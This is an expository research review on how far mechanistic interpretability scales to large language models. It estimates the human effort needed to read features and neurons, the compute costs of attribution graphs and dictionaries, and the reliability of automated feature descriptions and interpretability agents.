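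Students rated ConceptViz on ten questions with a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 4.33, for how easy the system was to learn, to 4.67, for the workflow and for willingness to use it again. One student said the tool quickly identified the right layer, and another said steering sometimes took several attempts to reveal anything. Li and colleagues didn't report how many students found a suitable feature or how long they took, and they didn't compare ConceptViz with another tool. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how quickly or accurately the students worked.

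The time limits are still useful as guesses by people who know the task. Li and colleagues considered 20 minutes reasonable for finding and checking one feature, or three an hour. The model was small, and software had already labelled the features, arranged them on a map and made them searchable.

*Exploring the neural landscape* (Woodman, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents NeuronautLLM, a tool that picks out the neurons with the most influence on a user's prompt. Two experts reviewed it, and five experts on language models took part in interviews and usability tests. Woodman and colleagues conclude that the tool is exceptionally usable and ready for real use. Their conclusion doesn't cover how many neurons an analyst can get through, though five people are often enough to discover that an interface is confusing. Several researchers helped build both ConceptViz and NeuronautLLM, so an outside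 test of either would be stronger evidence.

### How long would full coverage take?

Without a measured rate, one can still calculate how long it would take to examine every part of a model at different speeds. Assuming that a person works 2,000 hours a year,

$$\text{person-years} = \frac{\text{components} \times \text{minutes each}}{60 \times 2{,}000}$$

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted about 34 million features from a single point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 283 person-years. A team of 100 that started when the paper came out in May 2024 would not finish until early 2027, and Anthropic has long since replaced the model.

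About 65 percent of the features in that total never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and leaving them out reduces the work to about 98 person-years. Some of them may only be rare, however, and a rare feature could be the one an investigator most needs to find.

One minute is a convenient assumption that nobody has measured. It is long enough to read several passages on a dashboard, but not to type in test sentences or try steering. The table therefore also includes the 20 minutes that Li and colleagues allowed for each feature, and four hours, the time each neuron would have received if studying ten curve neurons had taken one working week. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent far longer than that.

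| Components | Number | Person-years at 1 minute | At 20 minutes | At 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features in all layers of Gemma-2-2b | 426,000 | 3.6 | 71 | 852 |
| Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | 459,000 | 3.8 | 76 | 918 |
| Features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, without the silent ones | 11.7 million | 98 | 1,950 | 23,400 |
| Transcoder features for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 250 | 5,000 | 60,000 |
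| All features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 283 | 5,667 | 68,000 |

A small team could glance at every component of a small open model within a year, but checking each one properly would take decades of labour. Doing the same for the Claude models would take thousands of years. Even at ten seconds per feature, the 34 million features would take 47 person-years, and ten seconds is barely enough to read a label and decide whether it looks plausible.

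The arithmetic supports OpenAI's 2023 remark that inspecting neurons by hand scales badly to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* was an early attempt to automate this work. It used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, though many of the explanations were poor.

### Can an analyst read only the relevant parts?

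An analyst with a specific question needs to read only the features that are active on the prompt. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found an average of fewer than 300 active features per token. At one minute each, a person could read the features for one token in under five hours.

Birardi and Paulo's experiments suggest that a short list of features picked by hand can work nearly as well as a much longer one sorted by software, at least on one of the most studied prompts in the field. They took prompts about cities in the 49 states other than Texas and tried to make Gemma-2-2b answer "Austin" to each by weakening the features for the prompt's own state and strengthening features from the Dallas graph. They succeeded for 38 of the 49 states using the twenty or so features that a person had picked from that graph, for 40 using features from the 458 that their software had sorted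 into groups, and for none using random features.

In this experiment the researchers already had a prompt that produced the behaviour they wanted to explain, so software could find the active features without labels. Someone looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of doesn't have such a prompt, and has to search the features another way.

The usual alternative to reading through every feature is to search by words, which only works if every feature already has a description. ConceptViz compares the user's query with explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. Because a model has already described every feature, the analyst can be selective, but will tend to miss features that the model described badly.

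A demonstration by Li and colleagues includes one such error. A search for "plant" led a user to a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics", but one of the passages that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory. The user noticed because the tool highlights passages that activate a feature strongly but don't fit its label. Someone searching for factories probably wouldn't have opened that feature.

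Labels based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow. Templeton and colleagues describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature whose strongest activations nearly all refer to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security". An analyst who relies on the name may misjudge what the feature does, or miss it when searching for monuments.

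Other things in the model have no feature for an analyst to find. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the model's activations, so as much as 35 percent may be missing from the list of features an analyst can search.

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by searching with examples instead of descriptions. In another demonstration of ConceptViz, a user who had found one superhero feature selected names such as Superman and Batman and searched for other features that responded to them. The search led to a feature for characters from film franchises, which responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules. It also found three features in parts of the map labelled technical, medical and scientific, where a search for superheroes would not have led. The user opened one of those three and found that the passages that activated it most strongly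 had nothing in common. Searching by example finds features that a search by label would miss, but the analyst has to spend time rejecting irrelevant ones.

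## What becomes harder to explore as models grow?

An analyst with a specific question can ignore most of a model, but the relevant part still grows with the model, as does the computing needed to display it. Better software or more chips would remove some of the resulting limits, but not all.

### More neurons on every token

In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons language models need for each token, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. On each token, it kept a model's most active neurons and set the rest to zero. It looked for the smallest share of neurons each model could keep without its loss rising by more than 2.9 percent, the increase Tigges and colleagues had reported for one Qwen model.

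Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token. The number needed also rose in the three other families of dense models, which run every token through all their neurons.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of size |
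|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

The families cover very different size ranges, so the last column converts each rise into a rough rate per doubling. These rates still differ by a factor of three, so using them to predict the count for a trillion-parameter model would be rash.

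Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. inneratom-ai tested six such models. Of two in the Granite family, the larger again needed more neurons per token, mostly because it has more layers. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied is also a mixture of experts. They reported that it kept 7.8 percent of its active neurons, but that figure leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the figure to about 18 percent.

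At one minute per neuron, a person would take about six working weeks to read the neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs for one token, and almost two and a half years for the largest. Nobody would read them all, because many probably maintain the grammar or topic and are irrelevant to any particular question. Software can rank neurons by their effect on one answer. A dictionary of features shortens the list much further, to about a hundred per token by Ameisen and colleagues' count, although it misses some of the model's activity. Better software therefore largely removes this limit for someone who knows which answer to explain, but it helps much less for someone who wants to know everything the model was doing at that moment.

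### Longer texts and far more links

Explaining an answer also means tracing how features affect one another, and the number of possible links grows much faster than the text. If each token has $k$ active features and the text has $n$ tokens, there are $N = kn$ active features, and the number of pairs is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} \approx \frac{k^2 n^2}{2}$$

If, for illustration, each token has 100 active features, a prompt of 20 tokens has 2,000 active features and about 2 million pairs of them. A text 100 times as long, with 2,000 tokens, has 200,000 active features and about 20 billion pairs, which is 10,000 times as many pairs.

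In an attribution graph, a feature can influence only features in later layers, at the same position in the text or further on. If active features are about equally common in every layer, roughly half of the pairs of active features can't form a link. The number of remaining pairs still grows with the square of the text's length.

2,000 tokens is not long by current standards. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and an agent that spends hours on a program also reads files, error messages and its own earlier notes. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 10 million active features and 50 trillion pairs.

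The first obstacle is the memory and computation required. At four bytes per link, 20 billion links take up 80 gigabytes, and 50 trillion take up 200 terabytes. The software described earlier makes one backward pass for each feature it traces, so the 2,000-token text needs 100 times as many passes as the 20-token prompt, each over 100 times as much text. More chips would help, and so would software that works backward from the answer and drops weak links, though it could miss a path made up of many weak links.

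The second obstacle is choosing what to explain. An attribution graph covers one next token, and a transcript may contain thousands. If an agent gradually reasons its way to deleting the wrong file, the mistake may not be in any single token. With more compute, analysts could produce a graph for every token, but a person or program would still have to decide which ones to read.

Attribution graphs usually treat attention patterns as given and don't explain them, so they may also leave out more of what matters in a long text than in a short one. In an agent's transcript, for example, we may well need to explain why the model attended to one line of a file and not another.

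An analyst could avoid the problem of length by ignoring individual texts and reading the links between features from the weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried this. Part of the connection between any two features $i$ and $j$ is a number, $V_{ij}$, that is the same for every text. But nearly all features are connected in this way, including features that are never active together. The researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many had no clear relation to games. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs, so there can be a great many meaningless connections.

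Their remedy was to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the two features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. Many more of the top connections now made sense. But some connections with a tiny $V_{ij}$ also ranked near the top purely because the two features often appear together, and the method deals poorly with features that suppress others. More computing would make the averages more accurate, but solving these two problems requires a better method.

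### Waiting for the screen to respond

Explorers expect a feature's dashboard to open at once, so software has to compute and store its passages, histogram and promoted tokens beforehand. Neuronpedia's page for feature 9061 in one dictionary for Gemma 3 12B also lists similar features and shows two machine-written explanations. One is "direct effect of policies", and the other describes a preference for long words with a lot of content. Neither explanation has a score, and visitors can ask for another.

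Storing the finished dashboards is fairly cheap. If each took 100 kilobytes, 30 million of them would take 3 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. The main expense is running the model over enough text to fill them.

Stored results cover only the texts and experiments that someone has already chosen to run. To try a new sentence or steer a feature, an explorer has to run the model itself, and a frontier model may need many chips. testingthewaters wants researchers to test their findings on stranger material, such as gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. A dashboard built from ordinary web pages may contain little of this, so an explorer who relies on it gets quick answers, but mostly about familiar text.

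Useful evidence on how much delay matters comes from outside interpretability. More than a decade ago, in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer asked 16 people experienced in data analysis to explore two large datasets, one of 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing service and the other of 140 million records of US flights. People had up to 30 minutes with each and said aloud what they noticed. For one dataset, the researchers added half a second to every operation that queried the data, without telling the participants. They had first tried a full second in a pilot, but people found the system unusable.

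The tool linked several charts, so moving the mouse over a bar in one chart highlighted the matching data in the others. The highlighting normally took 20 milliseconds, and the delay raised that to 520. With the delay, people moved the mouse less, used the highlighting less and covered less of the data. They also made observations, generalisations and hypotheses at a lower rate. They didn't stop earlier or ask fewer questions, which suggests that they were still interested.

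People who had the slow version first still made fewer observations and generalisations per minute in their second session, when the tool was fast. Yet 6 of the 16 participants hadn't noticed any difference in speed, and 15 didn't think the delay had affected how they worked. Researchers therefore can't rely on users to tell them that an exploration tool is too slow.

Liu and Heer studied only sixteen people, and counted what they said without checking whether it was correct. The delay also didn't significantly affect how often people zoomed, which already took a full second. Moving the mouse across an attribution graph while the dashboards change beside it is much like highlighting linked charts, so an extra half-second there could do real harm. Waiting for a new graph is more like zooming, so an extra half-second probably matters little. In a doctoral thesis, Battle (2017) found that longer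 delays affected people's strategies more, and that people who already knew the subject were more susceptible to delays.

Programmers have standard ways to reduce such delays. Course slides from the University of Washington (2025) recommend leaving heavy queries to a database, computing summaries in advance, loading what the user will probably want next, and showing a quick estimate from a sample. An exploration tool could, for example, load the dashboards of a node's strongest neighbours before the user clicks on them. Better software can remove most of the waiting when people browse, but live experiments on very large models also require money to pay for chips.

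### Who can open the model, and who can afford a dictionary?

An outsider who can't get a model's weights can't explore its internals, even with better software or chips. For the leading closed models, only the company can grant that access.

Even people who have a model's weights may need a dictionary of its features, and some kinds of dictionary become much larger as models get deeper. A cross-layer transcoder, for example, needs a separate set of weights for each pairing of a layer its features read from and a layer they write to, or $L(L+1)/2$ sets for a model with $L$ layers. A 20-layer model needs 210 sets and an 80-layer model needs 3,240. Each set is usually larger in the deeper model too, because deeper models tend to be wider.

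Google DeepMind's technical paper on Gemma Scope 2 describes training cross-layer transcoders with software that skipped most of the calculations, since only a few features are active at a time. This made the work grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of transcoder parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers, and the researchers had to split them across many chips. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The three larger models got separate dictionaries for every layer, plus a joint one that covers only four layers.

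Even so, the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025). That is over 20 times the combined parameter count of the five models, and even the largest of the five is small compared with a frontier model.

Some of this work carries over to new versions of a model. To make dictionaries for the versions of Gemma that follow instructions, the researchers started from the ones they had trained on the original versions. A company could probably do the same whenever it fine-tunes a model, but would need a new dictionary after training a model from scratch. An analyst who has to wait for that dictionary may be studying an outdated model.

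More computing power seems to lift this limit for the companies that own the models. Anthropic, for example, has 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that others can use single-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons instead.

### Are the parts of larger models easier to read?

These limits would matter less if each part became easier to understand as models grew. That might happen, because a larger network has more neurons and so may not have to use each one for several features.

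Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the idea on nine image models. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit (a neuron, or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places) and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. About 30 people judged each of 767 units. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

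When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did no better on larger models or on models trained on more data. They did slightly worse on the newest models than on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the classifier in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues had studied curve neurons.

The 80 percent figure overstates how interpretable all nine models are, because the new images were the most extreme ones available. The researchers repeated the test on two models with images from the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate a unit very strongly. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when people had only synthetic pictures to learn from. People had learned what a unit responds to most, but much less about how it usually behaves.

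The models in this test of "scale" were also modest in size, ranging from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't include the largest vision model of the time because its developers hadn't released the weights, though they doubted it would have changed their conclusion. Testing more units was also expensive. They estimated that having people rate all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

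A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people with software. The program measures how similar each new image $q$ is, on average, to the strong examples $E^+$ and the weak examples $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-), \qquad p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The function $s$ gives the average similarity, $q^+$ is the correct choice and $q^-$ is the wrong one. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into $p$, the estimated probability of choosing correctly, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tests.

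The scores matched people's results closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. Even with perfect scores, random variation in the human answers would have kept the correlation across units from going much above 0.80. The researchers then used the program to pick the easiest and hardest units in two models before anyone had rated them. When 236 people took the test, they did best on the units the program had rated easiest and worst on those it had rated hardest.

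Zimmermann and colleagues scored the readability of more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human raters. GoogLeNet had the highest average score. More accurate models tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5, but wider layers had more readable ones. If these relationships are causal, the effect of growth on readability depends on whether a model adds neurons to each layer or adds more layers. Average scores for whole models ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and much of the difference came from a minority of units that were almost unreadable.

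*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later found a flaw in the test. It replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about what a unit responds to, so people should have scored 50 percent. They scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, because they could rule out the image that looked like the weak examples. Measured from these new baselines, ResNet-50 falls behind ViT-B/32, although it had scored higher in the 2023 results, 83 percent to 80.

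The program very likely has the same flaw, since its formula raises the score when the wrong image resembles the weak examples, so its ranking of 835 models may partly reflect how easy it is to eliminate the wrong answer.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating options. People saw examples of an SAE feature, then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to respond or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 377 people and six models. Four were foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections for many different uses, and two were older-style classifiers trained on labelled images. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, people scored 86 with features from the classifier that was the same size as the foundation models, and between 71 and 80 with features from the four foundation models.

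The researchers found no significant link between readability and performance on standard vision tasks, but six models are too few to detect any but a very strong link. Features were easier to read when they responded to a small area of the image. The only direct comparison of size is between the two classifiers. The larger scored 86 on clicking and the smaller about 80, while people's descriptions fitted the images equally well for both. This one pair is slight evidence that larger models are easier to read.

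*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also gives some support to the hopeful view. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, an older design for image models, usually scored as less readable on its computed measures, as did vision transformers. The different measures show no consistent trend. They give no good reason to expect readability to improve with size alone, and the finding that it gets worse looks less secure than in 2024.

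Analysts also can't trust their own sense of how well they understand a model. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people felt most confident about features from a model called DINOv2, but DINOv2 came last on the clicking task, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to language models, because people judge text differently from pictures. Cammarata's results suggest that neurons stay readable in very large open models, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent estimate. Its results so far suggest that mixtures of experts can make neurons look simpler than they are. Among the tokens that the router sends to an expert, a neuron in that expert often seems very selective, with its strongest activations on only a few different tokens. In two models, sorting the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering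 method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. An explorer would still find such a neuron easy to read, because it never processes the other tokens, but would also have to explain why the router chose that expert.

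## How do automated explanations and interpretability agents work?

One-pass labelling and interpretability agents both produce a short written description of each feature, which a second language model can score. Only agents run experiments to improve their descriptions, so agents cost much more per feature.

### From passages to a description

Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, describes SAE features in one pass and then scores the descriptions. Its developers, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, ran two open models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded when each feature was active (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). For each feature, they then showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating words marked and the strength of each activation listed, and asked what the passages had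 in common. In an example from EleutherAI, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", and a good description would be "common idioms".

The explanation depends on which passages the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest activations, the descriptions were short and specific but often didn't fit weaker activations. Using passages from the whole range of activations produced descriptions that scored better on average, but some were too broad to mean much.

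Some features never get a description, because nothing in the sample activates them. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 percent of the features on each layer never activated on the 10 million tokens when the model processed them in batches of 256. With batches of 1,024 tokens, only 5 percent never activated. A passage of 32 tokens also can't show that a feature depends on something much earlier in a document, and Paulo and colleagues left such features for later work.

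A simple way to get better descriptions is to generate several and keep the one that scores highest. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated 25 candidates at a time for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. They show five candidates for one neuron in the last layer. The passages that activated this neuron most strongly were in English, Russian and Italian and had no topic in common. The candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A person skimming the passages for a shared subject could easily have missed the shared letters. The method works only if better descriptions reliably get higher scores.

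### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI introduced the oldest of the common scores, simulation, in its 2023 study of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explain how it worked. GPT-4 read the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most and wrote a description. A second copy of GPT-4 saw only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$:

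$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Suppose the text is "he was over the moon" and the idiom feature's activations on the five words are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 6. A simulator given only the explanation "common idioms" might predict 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5. The correlation between predictions and activations is $20/\sqrt{24 \times 30}$, or about 0.75. Doubling all the predictions would not change it, because correlation does not depend on scale.

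Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly on this test. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. OpenAI also paid contractors to write descriptions, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. Scores fell sharply for larger models, which was a bad sign for using the method on frontier models. But GPT-4 is now an old explainer, and part of the trouble was the choice to explain neurons. When the researchers instead searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe, the average score rose from 0.147 for the layer's neurons to 0.718 for those directions.

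A description can predict activations well without capturing what the neuron does to the model's output. OpenAI therefore proposed a stricter test that replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs. Atkinson and Feucht give its score as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\text{sim}},\, m)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\text{mean}},\, m)\right]}$$

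where $m$ is the model's normal prediction of the next token, $m_{\text{sim}}$ is its prediction with the simulated activations, and $m_{\text{mean}}$ is its prediction with the neuron fixed at its average. JSD measures how far apart two predictions are. A score of 1 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 0 means that the description was no more useful than the average. This test was expensive, so OpenAI mostly relied on correlation.

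Simulation is expensive too, because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Delphi's detection score only asks a judge model whether a whole passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that did, with ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that didn't. A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{active passages}} + \frac{\text{correct "no" answers}}{\text{inactive passages}}\right)$$

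If a judge given the description "common idioms" accepts four of five active passages and rejects four of five inactive ones, the score is (0.8 + 0.8)/2, or 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5. The inactive passages are needed because a description as broad as "English text" would fit every active passage. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, most human studies of neuron explanations have checked only whether an explanation matches the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

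Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right words. The software marks "over the moon" in one sentence and some unrelated words in another, and the judge decides which sentences have the correct words marked. Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree. For example, a feature might respond to "the" only in legal documents but have the description "the word 'the'". The judge would do well at fuzzing, because the correct marks are always on "the", but badly at detection, because nearly every passage contains the word.

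With Llama 70B as the judge, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper of two ways to run simulation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that detection and fuzzing together correlate at 0.61 with simulation and take about a seventeenth of the time. The cheaper scores also agree with human ratings about as well as simulation does. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages, and the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

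All three scores concern what activates a feature. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. For features like this, Paulo and colleagues strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more likely the judge finds the description $z$ after reading the changed text $i$ than after reading the normal text $g$:

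$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so some features that seem meaningless under the usual pipeline can be explained by describing their effects. The neuron that promotes "John" is an example. Shone and Dunlap note that Choi and colleagues' software described it without mentioning the name.

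### Can we trust the score of a single feature?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly, each time changing one thing that shouldn't matter much, such as which passages the software happened to draw. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

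which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every repeat gives each feature the same score, and about 0 if the differences between features are just noise. The researchers consider anything below 0.5 poor.

These are their results for Pythia-160M, a very small model:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
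| The passages drawn | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

With simulation or detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. The results for an eight-billion-parameter model were similar. Some of the variation between collections of texts may be real, since a feature for programming code will look different on Wikipedia. Such differences can't explain the low values when only the draw changed.

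Fuzzing did especially badly when the researchers only reworded the description, which should have made almost no difference. Yet fuzzing had agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' test. That test used other models and settings, so both findings may be right, but fuzzing looks like a poor choice as the only score.

The averages were much more stable. Across four collections of texts, the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. We can learn very little about a feature from its score in one run, but an average over hundreds of features does give some information about a pipeline. However, van der Ben and colleagues warn that differences between kinds of SAE were smaller than those caused by the choices in the table.

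### Agents that choose their own experiments

OpenAI's 2023 study included a simple revision step in which GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to its own description of a neuron, was given the neuron's activations on them, and revised the description. This raised the scores. In 2024, a team led by MIT researchers introduced MAIA, an agent that studies image models mainly through such experiments.

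Atkinson and Feucht describe a system in which a user asked a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?", and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, received the question with a list of tools. The tools let it fetch the photographs that activated the neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit existing images and keep a log of its experiments. GPT-4V wrote a short program that called these tools, then used the resulting images and activations to choose its next experiment.

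Suppose the photographs that activate a neuron most all show corgis on a beach. The agent can generate images of a corgi in a forest and of a beach without a dog. If only the corgi activates the neuron, the beach was a coincidence, which the original photographs alone could not have shown. For a similar problem, MAIA's developers had it pick out neurons that recognised a dog breed whatever the background. A classifier trained on those neurons did better on new images than one trained on all the neurons.

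Later projects have kept this basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets its agent write several blocks of code for one experiment and reuse results from earlier ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label what image models have learned. The agent's instructions recommend small experiments with one to three new images or edits, and the software tells it to conclude after 25 rounds.

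An agent that studies language models can write its own test sentences, so it doesn't need an image generator. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, combines a loop that finds features with one that explains them.

To find features for, say, Spanish, the agent collects prompts in several languages and records every feature's activation on each. It groups prompts with similar activations, then tests statistically whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. It corrects for the large number of tests, drops features with only small differences, and has a language model screen the rest, which leaves between 0.2 and 4 percent of the candidates. The user therefore doesn't need to know which feature to ask about, as they did with earlier agents.

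To explain a feature, the agent writes 12 sentences that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It scores a description of the feature on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, then proposes a revision based on the weakest scores. In one case, the one-pass description was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised version identified informal French in discussions of technical problems, which the first had missed. For another feature, the descriptions "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored almost equally well, so the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

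Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description beat the one-pass description for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates alone don't show that revising helps. The agent could produce up to four revisions, and a win was counted if any of them ranked first. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would win 80 percent of the time. The right figure for chance may be lower, because the revisions for a feature are often very similar. The agent also revised its descriptions to improve the same measures that were used to pick the winner.

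*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. Its agents split a neuron's description into separate meanings, then revise each one using its correlation with real activations on text held back for testing. Revision raised the average correlation in every layer tested in three models, usually by between 0.05 and 0.10, and most of the gain came within about five rounds. The descriptions were still far from perfect, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66.

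### What did Goodfire find about neurons?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* describes the most ambitious use of agents so far. The interpretability company Goodfire published it in November 2026 as a companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. They argue that its neurons are sparse, have few separate functions and are predictable from short descriptions.

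The evidence for sparsity is that silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai explains that the experiment kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen. The result suggests that an explorer can usually ignore a neuron when it is only weakly active. It doesn't mean that 92.2 percent of neurons are useless, because the strongest neurons differ from token to token. A small average rise in loss could still hide serious damage on a few unusual tokens, and sparsity doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the neurons that remain.

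When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model still needed only 12 percent of them to keep the rise in loss within the same limit.

Tigges and colleagues studied how many functions a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons drove its strong activations and which later ones used its output. They then grouped activations that worked in similar ways into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode that they named "Tornado".

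Liu and colleagues found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two other models. These counts can be consistent with the result from Tigges and colleagues, who grouped the computations a neuron took part in. Liu and colleagues grouped descriptions of the texts that activated it, and several kinds of text can lead to the same computation.

Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy, which shows that the descriptions contain real information about the neurons. Not every description would do this well against random text. van der Ben and colleagues also used random passages, and their average detection scores for Pythia were below 0.7, though those scores were for SAE features and used a somewhat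 different measure.

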